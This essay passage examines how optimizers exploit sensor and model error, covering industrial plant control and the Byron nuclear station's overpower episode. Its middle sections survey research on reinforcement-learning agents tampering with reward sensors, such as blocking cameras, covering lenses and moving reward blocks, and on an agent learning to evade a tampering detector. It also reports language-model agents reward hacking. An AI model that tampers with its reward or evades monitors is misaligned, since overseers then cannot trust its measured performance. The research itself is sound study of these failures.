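In the example with k = 2 and s = 0.4, suppose the error is in the model and the instruments are accurate. At d = 0.2 the model predicts a slope of zero, but the plant's true slope is −0.4. Adding −0.4 to the model's slope cancels the error, and the next solution is the true optimum.

Measuring the plant's slope is the hard part, and del Rio Chanona and colleagues call it challenging with noisy data. The simplest way is to run the plant at two nearby settings and divide the difference in score by the difference in setting. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the settings are 0.1 apart, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.71, which is larger than the slope. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 50 independent readings at each setting.

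The method also relies on the plant's instruments. If the error of slope *s* comes from a sensor instead of the model, the measured slope at d = 0.2 is zero, as predicted, so the method corrects nothing and the optimizer stays there. Removing the predictive model does not solve this problem. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, describe optimizers that act directly on a plant's measured outputs and settle where the cost calculated from those outputs has zero slope. This makes them robust to many disturbances, but a sensor error that varies with the setting would shift the point where they settle. This gap may partly reflect what optimization researchers choose to study. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, observe that research in the field usually assumes that quantities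 can be measured.

### Bias at a constraint

Many optimizers end up at a limit, such as the most impurity a customer will accept, because profit is highest there. If the sensor has a constant bias *b*, the optimizer holds the measured impurity at the limit *L*, and the true impurity settles at *L* − *b*. When the sensor reads low, *b* is negative and the true impurity exceeds the limit by the full size of the bias.

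This is why Marchetti and colleagues correct both the value and the slope of each constraint. Plant operators can also keep a safety margin, though this reduces profit somewhat. If the best operating point lies inside the limit by more than the bias, the error does no harm. But when the error varies with the setting, moving towards the limit can create the bias that causes a violation, as happened with the soft sensor whose slope was wrong.

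Random errors are also a problem if the optimizer has many options. Suppose that ten profitable operating points all have a true impurity of 2.6% against a limit of 2.5%, and that a model's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Each point has a 16% chance of appearing acceptable, but the chance that at least one does is 82%. An optimizer that selects the most profitable point predicted to meet the limit would therefore usually select one that breaks it.

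### How much the errors vary, and how wide the search is

The selection view explains harm only if errors differ between the options the optimizer can reach. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so on average the winner looks better than it is. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its errors average to zero.

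Errors at neighbouring settings of a plant are likely to be similar, since the same instruments and model produce them. If every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, the part they share cannot affect the choice, and the overestimate from choosing among equally good options is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, 100 options give an overestimate of 0.79 standard deviations, less than three independent options would give. Treating the errors at all the settings as independent therefore exaggerates how much error an optimizer can find.

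The search must also be wide enough. For random errors, increasing the number of options from 10 to 100 adds less than one standard deviation to the overestimate. For a systematic error, how far the optimizer can move matters more than the number of options. In the first numerical example, if a limit kept the optimizer within 0.05 of the true optimum, the true loss would be 0.0025 instead of 0.04. Models with many inputs allow much wider searches, so false optima in process models and robot rewards computed from camera images are the harder cases.

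### Can repeated measurement solve the problem?

One objection is that a plant can measure again. If errors are random, averaging 25 readings of each option cuts the standard deviation of the error to a fifth, and the overestimate among ten equal options falls from 1.54 to 0.31. Engineers could also take new readings of the winning option alone, since the errors in those readings did not affect which option was selected.

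The statistical version of this is to choose with one set of data and evaluate with another. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) show in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* that the optimizer's curse also affects continuous decisions based on limited data, and that splitting the data corrects it but leaves less data for making the decision. Cross-validation repeats the split in different ways, which takes more computing. They propose a formula that estimates the bias and subtracts it without splitting the data.

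Repetition does nothing about an error that all the readings share. Arbuzov gives the variance of an average of *k* errors, each with variance σ² and with a correlation of ρ between any two, as

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

This cannot fall below ρσ², however large *k* becomes. Arbuzov's example is a panel of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging cuts the random part of the panel's error to 0.29 of one judge's, but it reduces bias only as much as averaging over 1.1 independent judges would. Readings from a single fouled thermometer are a more extreme case, because they all have the same bias. Averaging them would help an optimizer find d = s/k more precisely and make engineers more confident in the wrong answer.

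Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that even unlimited data may not help. In one example, the outcome rises in a straight line as a setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited noise-free data from the whole range fits a straight line through the origin. The fit looks good, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer chooses 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the peak and the true outcome is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because each half gives the same line. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop is artificial, but argue that problems with many inputs have more places where such errors can go unnoticed.

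Their second test simulates the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no method of assignment could do better than chance. The usual procedure is to fit a model, optimize the assignments and then use a model to predict the result. It still gave estimated gains of around 60%, while published studies of the real problem had reported 22% to 75%. The simulation is good evidence that selection can produce a large apparent gain when there is no real one, although the errors come from a prediction model rather than physical sensors.

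Many machine-learning methods use shrinkage, deliberately pulling their estimates towards zero to avoid fitting noise. In the same work, Bastani and colleagues show that an optimizer can exploit the resulting bias. For example, a side reaction might ruin the product only at high temperatures, where a plant has few records. A model that shrinks the estimated effects of rarely recorded conditions will understate the damage, and the optimizer will raise the temperature. Smith and Winkler's correction works if the prior is right for the options in question, but it gives no protection when the prior implies that an unfamiliar hazard is probably small.

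Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating a policy on recorded outcomes from cases where the actual decision happened to match the one the policy would have made. After they shared their criticism with the researchers behind the refugee studies, one of the teams ran this evaluation and showed that its method brought real gains. The evaluation requires past decisions that were partly random, with known probabilities. Routine plant records rarely meet these conditions, because operators choose setpoints for a reason and seldom try the ones an optimizer would propose.

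## The view that learning agents corrupt their own measurements

The errors described so far come from instruments, models and operating conditions. AI safety researchers add another source, the agent itself. If an agent's reward comes through a sensor, an action that improves the reading can earn as much reward as doing the task, and training makes actions that earn more reward more likely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, say an agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. By that standard, any agent that learns from a measured reward has a control incentive over its sensor. It will learn to control the sensor only if its actions can affect the sensor and it happens to try one that works during training.

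### A dim corner and a covered lens

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward each minute equal to the share of the floor in view that its camera reports as clean. The floor starts 30% clean. In good light the camera is accurate, and if the robot cleans there for an hour, the share averages 80% and the robot earns 48 of a possible 60 points. In one corner, the light is too dim for the camera to detect dirt, so it reports the floor as completely clean. A robot that parks there for the hour earns 60 points, but the floor stays 30% clean, and an accurate camera would have given it 18.

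The robot could also put a cloth over the lens so the camera detects no dirt. If this takes five minutes, during which the camera still reports 30%, the robot earns 5 × 0.3 + 55 × 1 = 56.5 points. The true score is again 18. Training on the measured reward therefore favours the corner over the cloth, and the cloth over cleaning. If the owner puts a lamp in the corner, the cloth earns the highest measured reward.

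Let *x* be the robot's position and *z* the condition of its lens, so that the error is b(x, z). When the robot's actions change these to *x′* and *z′*, the error changes by

b(x′, z′) − b(x, z) = [b(x′, z) − b(x, z)] + [b(x′, z′) − b(x′, z)]

The left bracket is error that the robot finds by moving, and the right bracket is error that it causes by altering the sensor. The corner's error of 0.7 is all in the left bracket, and the cloth's error of 0.7 is all in the right. Someone who carried the same camera around the house before training would find the corner's error but not the cloth's. The selection view already explains the corner, so the corruption view adds something only if agents also learn to alter their sensors, for example by covering the lens.

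### The corrupt reward problem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. They added a corruption function *C*, which turns the true reward r(s) of a state *s* into the reward that the agent observes:

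r̂(s) = C(s, r(s))

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the corruption function *C* leaves them unchanged wherever the sensor works. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so *C* returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The agent learns from the observed reward r̂ but is judged by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy.

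This definition covers both the corner and the cloth, because a state can include the condition of the lens as well as the robot's position, so it cannot distinguish finding an error from causing one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat reward tampering as a special case of optimizing an imperfect reward at the expense of the true one. They call the line between tampering and other ways of gaming a reward "somewhat imprecise".

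An agent that sees only r̂ cannot, in general, tell a good state from a corrupted one. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing every possible world with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − r(s). The corruption function undoes this reversal before the agent sees the reward, so the observed rewards are the same in both worlds. For example, the lit floor could be 80% clean with an accurate camera, or 20% clean with a camera that reads 60 percentage points too high, and no action by the robot would produce a reading that distinguishes the two. The true scores in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so a policy that earns 48 true points in an hour of 60 steps in one world earns 12 in the other. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible.

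Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent designed to allow for a faulty sensor. It treats the observed reward as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects. Even when the agent is told that only a limited number of states are corrupt and that high true rewards are common, it still does almost as badly as possible in some worlds, as does an agent that treats every reading as correct. It favours whichever reading best indicates a high true reward, and that reading may come from a corrupt state.

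### What extra data and randomness can recover

The robot learns about the dim corner only by being in it. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do much better if it also learns about each state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen or getting a supervisor's evaluation back in the lab. They call this decoupled feedback. If the agent receives false reports in at most *q* states, it can learn a state's true reward by observing that state from at least one place known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* places, so that correct reports outnumber false ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so neither condition can hold everywhere unless the designers rule out corruption.

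Taking a majority of reports can correct for a dim corner, but not for a cloth over the robot's lens. If the house has 20 places and one is dim, *q* is 1 and three vantage points are enough. Once the robot can cover its lens, there are 40 states, because each place can be viewed with the lens bare or covered. At least 20 of these states give false reports, so the rule would require more than 40 vantage points. The robot would instead need a safe source, such as a person or a camera it cannot reach.

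If no other data are available, randomness can limit the damage. A quantilizing agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward. This works when good states far outnumber corrupt ones. If one state in a thousand is corrupt and high true rewards are plentiful, the average loss is at most about 0.06 per step on a scale of 0 to 1.

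Everitt and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where the best tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learner averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765, although its true reward varied widely between runs. A learner that chose its actions more randomly, but didn't quantilize, got a true reward of 0.111. But quantilizing would do little to prevent the agent from covering the lens with the cloth. If 10 of the 20 bare-lens states and all 20 covered ones pass the threshold, the agent will choose a covered state two-thirds of the time.

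### REALab

The corrupt tile in that grid was a fixed part of the map. Researchers at DeepMind wanted corruption to arise from the agent's physical actions. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which an avatar collects apples. The software stores the reward in the positions of two blocks, a base and an offset block, and the agent reads it as the distance between them along one axis. No separate channel delivers the reward, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object.

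The software repositions the offset block to record each new reward, so moving that block falsifies only one reading. But the software places the offset block relative to the base block's original position, so moving the base block biases every later reading.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents on a task with small apples worth 1 point and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

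| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward read from the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by disturbing the blocks, so its 6% measures accidental disturbance. The agent that read its reward from the blocks ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks, and carried them off.

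Uesato and colleagues trained the detector, a neural network, on examples of tampering. It penalised suspicious behaviour and ended the episode when its confidence was high enough. When tested on an agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode that involved tampering. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

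The approval agents received a score for how useful each action would be in the long run, and learned to maximise only the immediate score. They tampered when their route to the apples took them past a block, but did not go looking for one. In the more successful version, called decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks for approval of another, *k*, which it draws independently from the same policy. If disturbing the blocks adds *c* to the approval δ(k), training changes the policy π in proportion to

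(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)

where ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. The false bonus *c* depends on the action the agent took, which is independent of *k*, so the term containing *c* averages zero and training does not reinforce tampering. The proof assumes that a disturbance changes the approval of every action by the same amount. The experiment also had an unusually good supervisor, because the approval scores came from a network trained with secure access to the true reward.

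### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with simulated agents mostly use simpler worlds than REALab. In Farquhar and colleagues' Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent can score twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for different planning horizons and found that blocking the camera became more likely as the horizon grew. Trained neural networks also learn to block the camera. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original study's data, that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the exploit in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%.

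*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) comes closest to the robot with the cloth. The simulated agent had an action called COVER, which let it earn measured reward without dealing with the dirt. After 500 training episodes, it used COVER twice, made no deliveries, and earned a measured reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. A second agent, trained with a constraint against the exploit, never used COVER and earned a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. Its measured reward was also 23, so their owner could not have told from measured reward alone which agent was cleaning.

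Language models show a similar gap in a text version of an older test. In the original, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and walking into a bucket makes all of them look watered. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found that GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41. One of the other three models, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not explain the goal or the reward, so a model could have stepped into the bucket without understanding what it did.

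In another experiment, the chance to tamper ruined performance even though tampering was not the best strategy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on simulated tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. The agents also earned reward for satisfying built-in "needs". These grew over time, and useful actions such as picking up the key relieved them. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all the needs to zero. On the main task, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without this action and only 2 of 80 with it. An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total, while one that used the reset once or twice and also reached the goal could earn at least 1.46 in every layout Metoyer checked. The failed agents were choosing actions almost at random, so the easy reward seems to have disrupted learning instead of giving them a better goal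 to pursue.

### Planted opportunities

In all these experiments, the designers deliberately gave the agents a way to tamper. They put a bucket, a movable block or a reset action within easy reach, in worlds with few other things to do. In some tests on simulated robots, such as those in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), they programmed a sensor fault that gives extra reward. Even then, agents sometimes missed the opportunity. In REALab, when the blocks stood too far from the apples, the agents did not explore enough to discover what moving the blocks would do, and Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary training will reinforce tampering once an agent discovers it, but they don't show how often tampering is possible on real machines.

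Kumar and colleagues accept that many existing systems are secure. Simulators keep the reward separate from the simulated world, and robotics laboratories often keep the machines that calculate rewards away from the robot. Training industrial controllers on a simulator first adds some protection, because a controller cannot learn to tamper with sensors that the simulator treats as perfect. It could only learn to do so later, from data collected on the plant.

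The reply is that real feedback mechanisms are physical objects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, but that for a general-purpose agent, the computer storing the reward is inside it. In a robot or an industrial plant, the controller can corrupt its measurements without access to that computer. Engineers can lock the computer in another room, but a camera that detects dirt has to face the dirt and a flow meter has to sit in the flow, so whatever the controller does to the process may also affect the instrument.

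In real plants, some actions change a reading although nobody designed them to. At Darlington, the choice of control valve changed the ultrasonic meter's reading without altering the meter itself. A learned controller that came to prefer one valve because of this effect would have found an error, like the robot in the corner, rather than caused one. To cause an error, it would have to change the meter, perhaps by running the plant in a way that leaves deposits inside it. Deposits did bias the meters at Ringhals, but no controller had learned to produce them.

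### Evidence that an agent caused the error

Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that "actively" tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback mechanism working. For example, a cleaning robot might drive fast enough to raise dust, which settles on its lens and hides the dirt. Its reward would rise because of an error it caused, but it might drive fast only because that covers more floor.

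Replacing the sensor would show whether the instrument has changed. If a new camera in the same place gives the same false reading, the error comes from the place, but if it reads correctly, the old camera has changed. To find out whether the robot caused the change, its owner could run a second robot under a fixed program for the same number of hours and compare the lenses. Plant engineers could run similar tests with a spare flow meter and the fouling records from before the learned controller took over.

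To find out whether the false reward explains the behaviour, the designers would need to train another agent with the same opportunities but a reward that the sensor cannot falsify. If this agent drives just as fast, the dust is a side effect and the original robot caused the error incidentally. If it drives more slowly, the false reward was probably encouraging the speed. REALab's secure-reward agent provides such a comparison, and the difference between 78% and 6% is strong evidence that the reward caused most of the tampering.

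The way an agent tampers can also be evidence that it does so to increase its reward. The robot with the cloth gives up five minutes of cleaning, and the agent in Camera Dropbox spends steps blocking a camera, which earns nothing until later. Neither choice makes sense unless the interference leads to more reward. The REALab agent that evaded the detector is an even clearer case, because it found a new way to move the blocks when the old way stopped earning reward.

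Counting tampering actions is much less reliable. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) gave a free reset action to agents whose reward an automated search had selected, and their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The failed agents chose almost at random among seven actions, so they would have used the reset about once in every seven steps without preferring it. A drop in performance alone is also inconclusive, because the agents might have sought out the reset or merely failed to learn the task. Good behaviour can be misleading too. In a test of whether agents avoid being shut down, Çağatan and Zhao found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it walked straight onto the shutdown tile, which its written reasoning had identified as an item to collect.

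## Does seeking performance make sensor error worse in real plants?

The Byron nuclear station in Illinois is an unusually well-documented case of a plant coming to trust an inaccurate instrument. For various periods between May 2000 and August 2003, its two reactors exceeded their licensed power because flow meters installed to recover lost output read too low. Exceeding licensed power is a violation, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated and later released many of the documents. Engineers calculated a correction, managers approved it, and operators entered it into a computer and raised the power, all without a learned controller.

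### How a flow reading sets a reactor's power

Byron and its sister station, Braidwood, each have two reactors of the same design. Water heated by the reactor passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate stream, the feedwater, into steam for the turbine. Operators calculate the reactor's heat output from its effect on the feedwater:

Q = F(h₁ − h₀)

Here *F* is the mass of feedwater flowing per second, h₀ is the energy per kilogram of feedwater entering, and h₁ is the energy per kilogram of steam leaving. The full calculation includes some smaller flows, but a 1% error in *F* still causes an error of about 1% in *Q*.

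Both stations measured *F* with venturis. Deposits can make a venturi read high, which reduces the plant's output, as happened at Ringhals. Exelon, which ran both stations, installed ultrasonic meters to recover the lost output. These meters work on the same principle as the one at Darlington, and deposits in the venturi do not affect them.

In *Byron Station, Unit 1, Licensed Thermal Power Limit Verification*, Jury (2003) explains how Byron used ultrasonic flow measurements to correct its venturi readings. At least every nine months, staff divided the ultrasonic flow by the venturi flow to get a correction factor *C*. The plant computer then multiplied every venturi reading by *C* before calculating the power. A factor below 1 lowers the calculated power, so operators can raise the true power until the calculated power is back at the limit. If the venturi was right, the true power settles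 at 1/*C* times the limit.

Unit 1's factor averaged 0.976 after 2001. If the venturis were accurate, the reactor was running at 102.5% of its licensed 3,586.6 megawatts of heat, or 88 megawatts over. Because Byron aimed to run at its limit, underestimating the flow led directly to a violation, as with any bias at a constraint.

In 2003 Westinghouse issued two bulletins on possible errors in the flow meters it sold. Mark King (2006), in *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info*, forwarded them to a colleague at the NRC. (This King is not the process-control consultant.) Interference in the pipework can lengthen or shorten the measured travel time of the eddies, and a longer time makes the flow look slower. Westinghouse also noted that the meter's reading raises the power only if operators act on it.

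### A year of doubts before adoption

Exelon later turned the episode into a training case, *An AMAG Analogy* (2004), named after the company that developed the meters. It traces the project to 1998, when Exelon expected a small increase in output to bring in millions of dollars a year across several plants. The correction later gave each Byron unit roughly 23 megawatts of extra electricity, which would be worth about $5 million a year at an assumed price of $25 per megawatt-hour.

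Tests in spring 1999 suggested a correction of about 2% at Byron and 1% at Braidwood, according to Exelon's *Byron Thermal Power Measurement* (2003), a presentation to the NRC. Engineers found that Braidwood's result agreed with other instruments there, and in June the station raised its output by about 11 megawatts per unit. The correction would have raised Byron's output by 12 megawatts more per unit than Braidwood's. Byron delayed its increase because nobody could explain the difference.

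Much of the advice Byron received that summer was against the correction. Stone and Webster, an engineering firm, said it would be "imprudent" to raise power based on the meters without better plant data. An engineer from Exelon's Dresden station advised that, until someone explained the discrepancy, Byron should change its flow by no more than Braidwood had. The engineer also recommended a precision test of the plant's performance, but nobody carried it out. In July, the engineer responsible for thermal performance at Byron wrote, "I do not support using AMAG."

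In January 2000 a new engineering director called a meeting to settle the matter. Those present voted to go ahead, although four technical staff, including Byron's thermal performance engineer, voted against. The prevailing argument was that nobody had found anything wrong with the technology. Neither the report to Byron's senior managers nor an April briefing to Exelon's executives mentioned the opposition. In May 2000 Byron adopted corrections of 1.7% for Unit 1 and 1.6% for Unit 2.

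A month later, Braidwood's thermal performance engineer compared the two stations. Calculated power was nearly identical at all four units, but other instruments indicated that the Byron units were running about 1.36% higher. Either the ultrasonic meters were wrong, or many other instruments were wrong in the same direction and by about the amount needed to explain the difference. The engineer doubted the second explanation and recommended a review by someone with no stake in the result.

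By Jury's figures, the average correction before the reactors' licensed power went up in 2001 was 1.71% for the two Byron units and 0.48% for the two at Braidwood. The difference, 1.23 percentage points, is close to the engineer's 1.36%, so the comparison had detected roughly how far the two stations' corrections differed. It could not reveal any error the stations shared, however, and Braidwood's smaller correction later proved to be wrong too.

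### The missing output of 2001

In May 2001 the NRC allowed Byron to raise its licensed power by 5%, a change known as an uprate. Neither Byron unit could reach the new limit in its calculated power, although Braidwood's units later reached theirs. A turbine can pass only so much steam, so if a reactor is producing more steam than calculated, the turbine will reach its capacity before the calculated power reaches 100%.

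Byron's staff treated the problem as a shortage of output. According to NRC's *AMAG time line*, they opened bypasses around both units' high-pressure feedwater heaters to generate more electricity. These heaters take steam from the turbine, so bypassing them leaves more steam for generation, but the feedwater arrives colder and the reactor has to supply more heat per kilogram. In 2002 staff raised Unit 1's reactor coolant temperature to the highest value engineers had analysed so that they could close its bypass. If a unit's calculated power was below 100% by less than the error in its flow measurement, it was already above its licensed power, and any further increase in heat output made the violation worse.

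In January 2002 Byron's thermal performance engineer filed a formal report on the differences, which the NRC later released. At full calculated power, Byron Unit 1 would have higher pump flows, steam pressures and electrical output than Braidwood Unit 1. Braidwood was not higher on any indication the engineer reviewed. A supervisor recommended an independent review, but Exelon assigned the evaluation to the engineer who had raised the problem.

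The following month, two engineers from another Exelon region did review the meters. According to Exelon's training case, they suspected that both Byron units were running above their indicated power and thought the correction factors were most likely at fault, but they could not identify the cause and called for a deeper investigation. According to the NRC's inspection report, however, the reviewers concluded that Unit 1 was within its limit. Byron's site vice president then removed the corrections, and each unit lost about 23 megawatts of electrical output. His decision fits better with the reviewers' comments quoted in the training case.

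Five days later, Exelon's nuclear fuel department reported that fuel consumption data could neither confirm nor refute the meter readings. Byron then reinstated the corrections. In July the corporate engineering department concluded that staff had installed the meters correctly and recommended continuing to use them.

The evaluation begun in January finished that autumn without finding a cause. In its January 2003 presentation, Exelon told the NRC that the evaluation had found Byron within its licensed limit, though it acknowledged that the evaluator dissented. But Byron's own review committee had written that there was "insufficient information to know if we are within the license basis".

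### The discovery in August 2003

The NRC wrote to Exelon in January 2003 that Unit 1 might be above its limit. On 5 February, Jury, Exelon's regional director of licensing, replied that the unit was within the limit. As evidence, Jury described checks of the meter's installation, electronics and software, and reported that Unit 1's factor had stayed within 0.002 of 0.976 since the uprate. But a meter with a constant bias could also have produced a factor that steady.

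Exelon then began a test that did not depend on finding the cause. At both stations, four pipes branch from a larger pipe, the common header, to carry feedwater to the steam generators. Engineers put another ultrasonic meter on the header and compared its reading with the sum of the four branch readings. Kuczynski (2004), in *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow*, reports that Braidwood Unit 1 passed in May 2003 and that Byron Unit 1 failed in August, when the header reading and the sum differed by 1.572%. The maximum allowed was 0.70%.

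Byron stopped using the corrections on both units. Exelon's figures for the resulting cuts in electrical output were 32 megawatts at Byron 1, 22 at Byron 2 and 11 at Braidwood 2 (Hills, 2003, *Public Meeting to Discuss Operation Above the Licensed Thermal Power Limits*). Exelon initially estimated that Byron 1 might have exceeded its limit by about 1.5% and Byron 2 by 0.6% (NRC, 2003, *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003*). After a tracer test in February 2004 showed that the venturis had been accurate, Exelon raised the worst-case figures to 2.62% for Byron 1 and 1.88% for Byron 2.

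Kuczynski, the site vice president at Byron, reported that the excess power had no adverse effect on safety. Westinghouse and Exelon had repeated the safety analyses at 102.62% power, plus another 2% for uncertainty, and every analysis met its criteria. The NRC rated the violation as having very low safety significance, but found that Exelon had "missed several opportunities" to recognise it. INPO, the nuclear industry's own standards body, took the event more seriously and rated it significant. Crane (2004), in *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*, told Exelon's staff that INPO reserves this rating for events that could appreciably reduce a plant's safety or reliability.

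Kuczynski listed "a lack of questioning attitude" among the contributing causes, but engineers at three Exelon stations had questioned the meters since 1999. Their warnings had little effect because managers kept using the correction until someone could identify the fault.

### Did the wish for output favour the correction?

Random measurement error is too small to explain what happened at Byron. Jury gives the uncertainty of the ultrasonic flow as at most 0.69% at 95% confidence, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.35%. If a station kept such a meter only when it read low, the meters it kept would read 0.28% low on average. NRC's *Overpower Issues with Ultrasonic Flow Measurement (UFM)* (2004) counts 30 American units with this type of meter. Even the lowest-reading of 30 working meters would read only about 0.7% low on average, so Byron's meters must have had a fault.

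The size of the corrections at Byron was itself a warning. Jury gives the uncertainty of the venturi flow as 1.07%. If their errors are independent, the two instruments should agree to within √(1.07² + 0.69²), or 1.27%, about 95% of the time. The average corrections at Braidwood were all within this range, while those at Byron were all outside it. A fouled venturi could explain such a gap, but Jury reported that the correction factors showed no sign that fouling had changed since 1999.

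Selection could still affect which faults a plant tolerates. According to Westinghouse, interference can make the meter read high or low. If the meter had read 2% high, the correction would have required Byron to cut its output, but the station could have avoided this by going back to using the venturis alone. By Jury's figures, the correction improved the accuracy of the calculated power only from ±1.72% to ±1.56%, and both met the ±2% requirement. Managers would therefore have had little reason to keep a correction that reduced output.

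The events of February 2002 are the best evidence that Byron applied different standards to gains and losses. The station removed the corrections after an independent review found signs of overpower, then restored them on the basis of a letter that described the fuel data as inconclusive. If the aim had been to stay below the limit, inconclusive data would have been a reason to leave the corrections off. The omission of dissent from the executive briefing and the effort to reach 100% calculated power fit the same pattern.

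Some evidence also points to commercial pressure, although it is second-hand and dates from after the discovery. Stone, an NRC manager, recalled in an email (*Latest on AMAG at Braidwood*, 2004) that Exelon's investigation of its decision-making had listed stress or pressure from the corporate office. Stone was replying to an inspector's report that the corporate office had been penalising Braidwood for missing its output goal after the station stopped using the meters. This suggests what managers rewarded in early 2004, but does not show why they voted for the correction in 2000.

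Much of the record supports an innocent explanation. Byron waited a year before adopting a correction that was expected to raise revenue, and checked it with a second set of instruments. The NRC had approved the meter's design in March 2000, although it had not specifically reviewed its use for recovering lost output. Byron's correction was also within the range Jury reported for other plants, about 3% either way. Managers may simply have trusted a newer instrument with a smaller stated error, and so would have accepted a correction that agreed with it regardless of the effect on revenue.

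Separating these explanations would require knowing how the same managers treated a correction that reduced output, and Byron never had one. Other plants got factors above 1, but Jury does not describe what they did with them. Counting known failures would be misleading, because plants must report overpower, which breaks their licence, while running below the limit only loses money. NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007) attributes overpower at six nuclear plants to this type of meter, but errors in the other direction could be just as common and never appear in an event report.

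### Did higher power make the error larger?

Seeking performance could also make a sensor error worse by moving the plant to conditions where the instrument is less accurate. Jury's averages from before and after the uprates allow a rough check of this. The highest power levels come from the NRC's inspection report.

| Unit | Correction before uprate | Correction after uprate | Highest power, % of licence |
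|---|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | 1.80% | 2.39% | 102.62 |
| Byron 2 | 1.62% | 1.83% | 101.88 |
| Braidwood 1 | 0.40% | 0.85% | 101.07 |
| Braidwood 2 | 0.55% | 1.09% | 101.21 |

The correction increased at all four units, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Since the Byron tracer test showed that the venturis were accurate, the corrections there were almost entirely error. Westinghouse found that the factor at the affected plants varied by about 1% as power changed, though it should have stayed nearly constant. Exelon's preliminary explanation in September 2003 was that resonance in the feedwater pipes caused pressure pulses, which distorted the signal by an amount that depended on power.

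If this is right, the correction could have fed back on itself. Operators raised the power because the meter read low, and higher power made it read lower still. Let e₀ be the error before anyone acts on it, as a percentage of flow, and let it grow by *c* points for each 1% increase in power. Acting on a total error *e* raises power by about *e* percent, so

e = e₀ + ce, which gives e = e₀/(1 − c)

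At Byron 1, the error grew by 0.59 points during a 5% uprate, so *c* is about 0.12. The feedback would then have made the error about 13% larger than if operators had left the power alone, turning an initial error of 2.0% into 2.3%. If *c* were 0.5, the feedback would double the error, and at 1 the error would grow without limit.

These figures depend on the assumption that higher power caused the whole increase. Exelon modified the high-pressure turbines for the uprates, and Westinghouse did not know whether the interference had existed before them. In April 2004, Crane wrote that the technical root cause remained unknown. The table is therefore consistent with an error that grew as the plants sought more output, but it cannot show that higher power caused the growth.

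### Separating the effect of optimization from that of drift

For about a year after tests in spring 1999, the Byron station had a correction of roughly 2% but did not use it, so the error did no harm. Once operators started using a similar correction, the reactors exceeded their power limits. This comparison supports the wrong-instrument view, since acting on the false reading was enough to cause the overpower.

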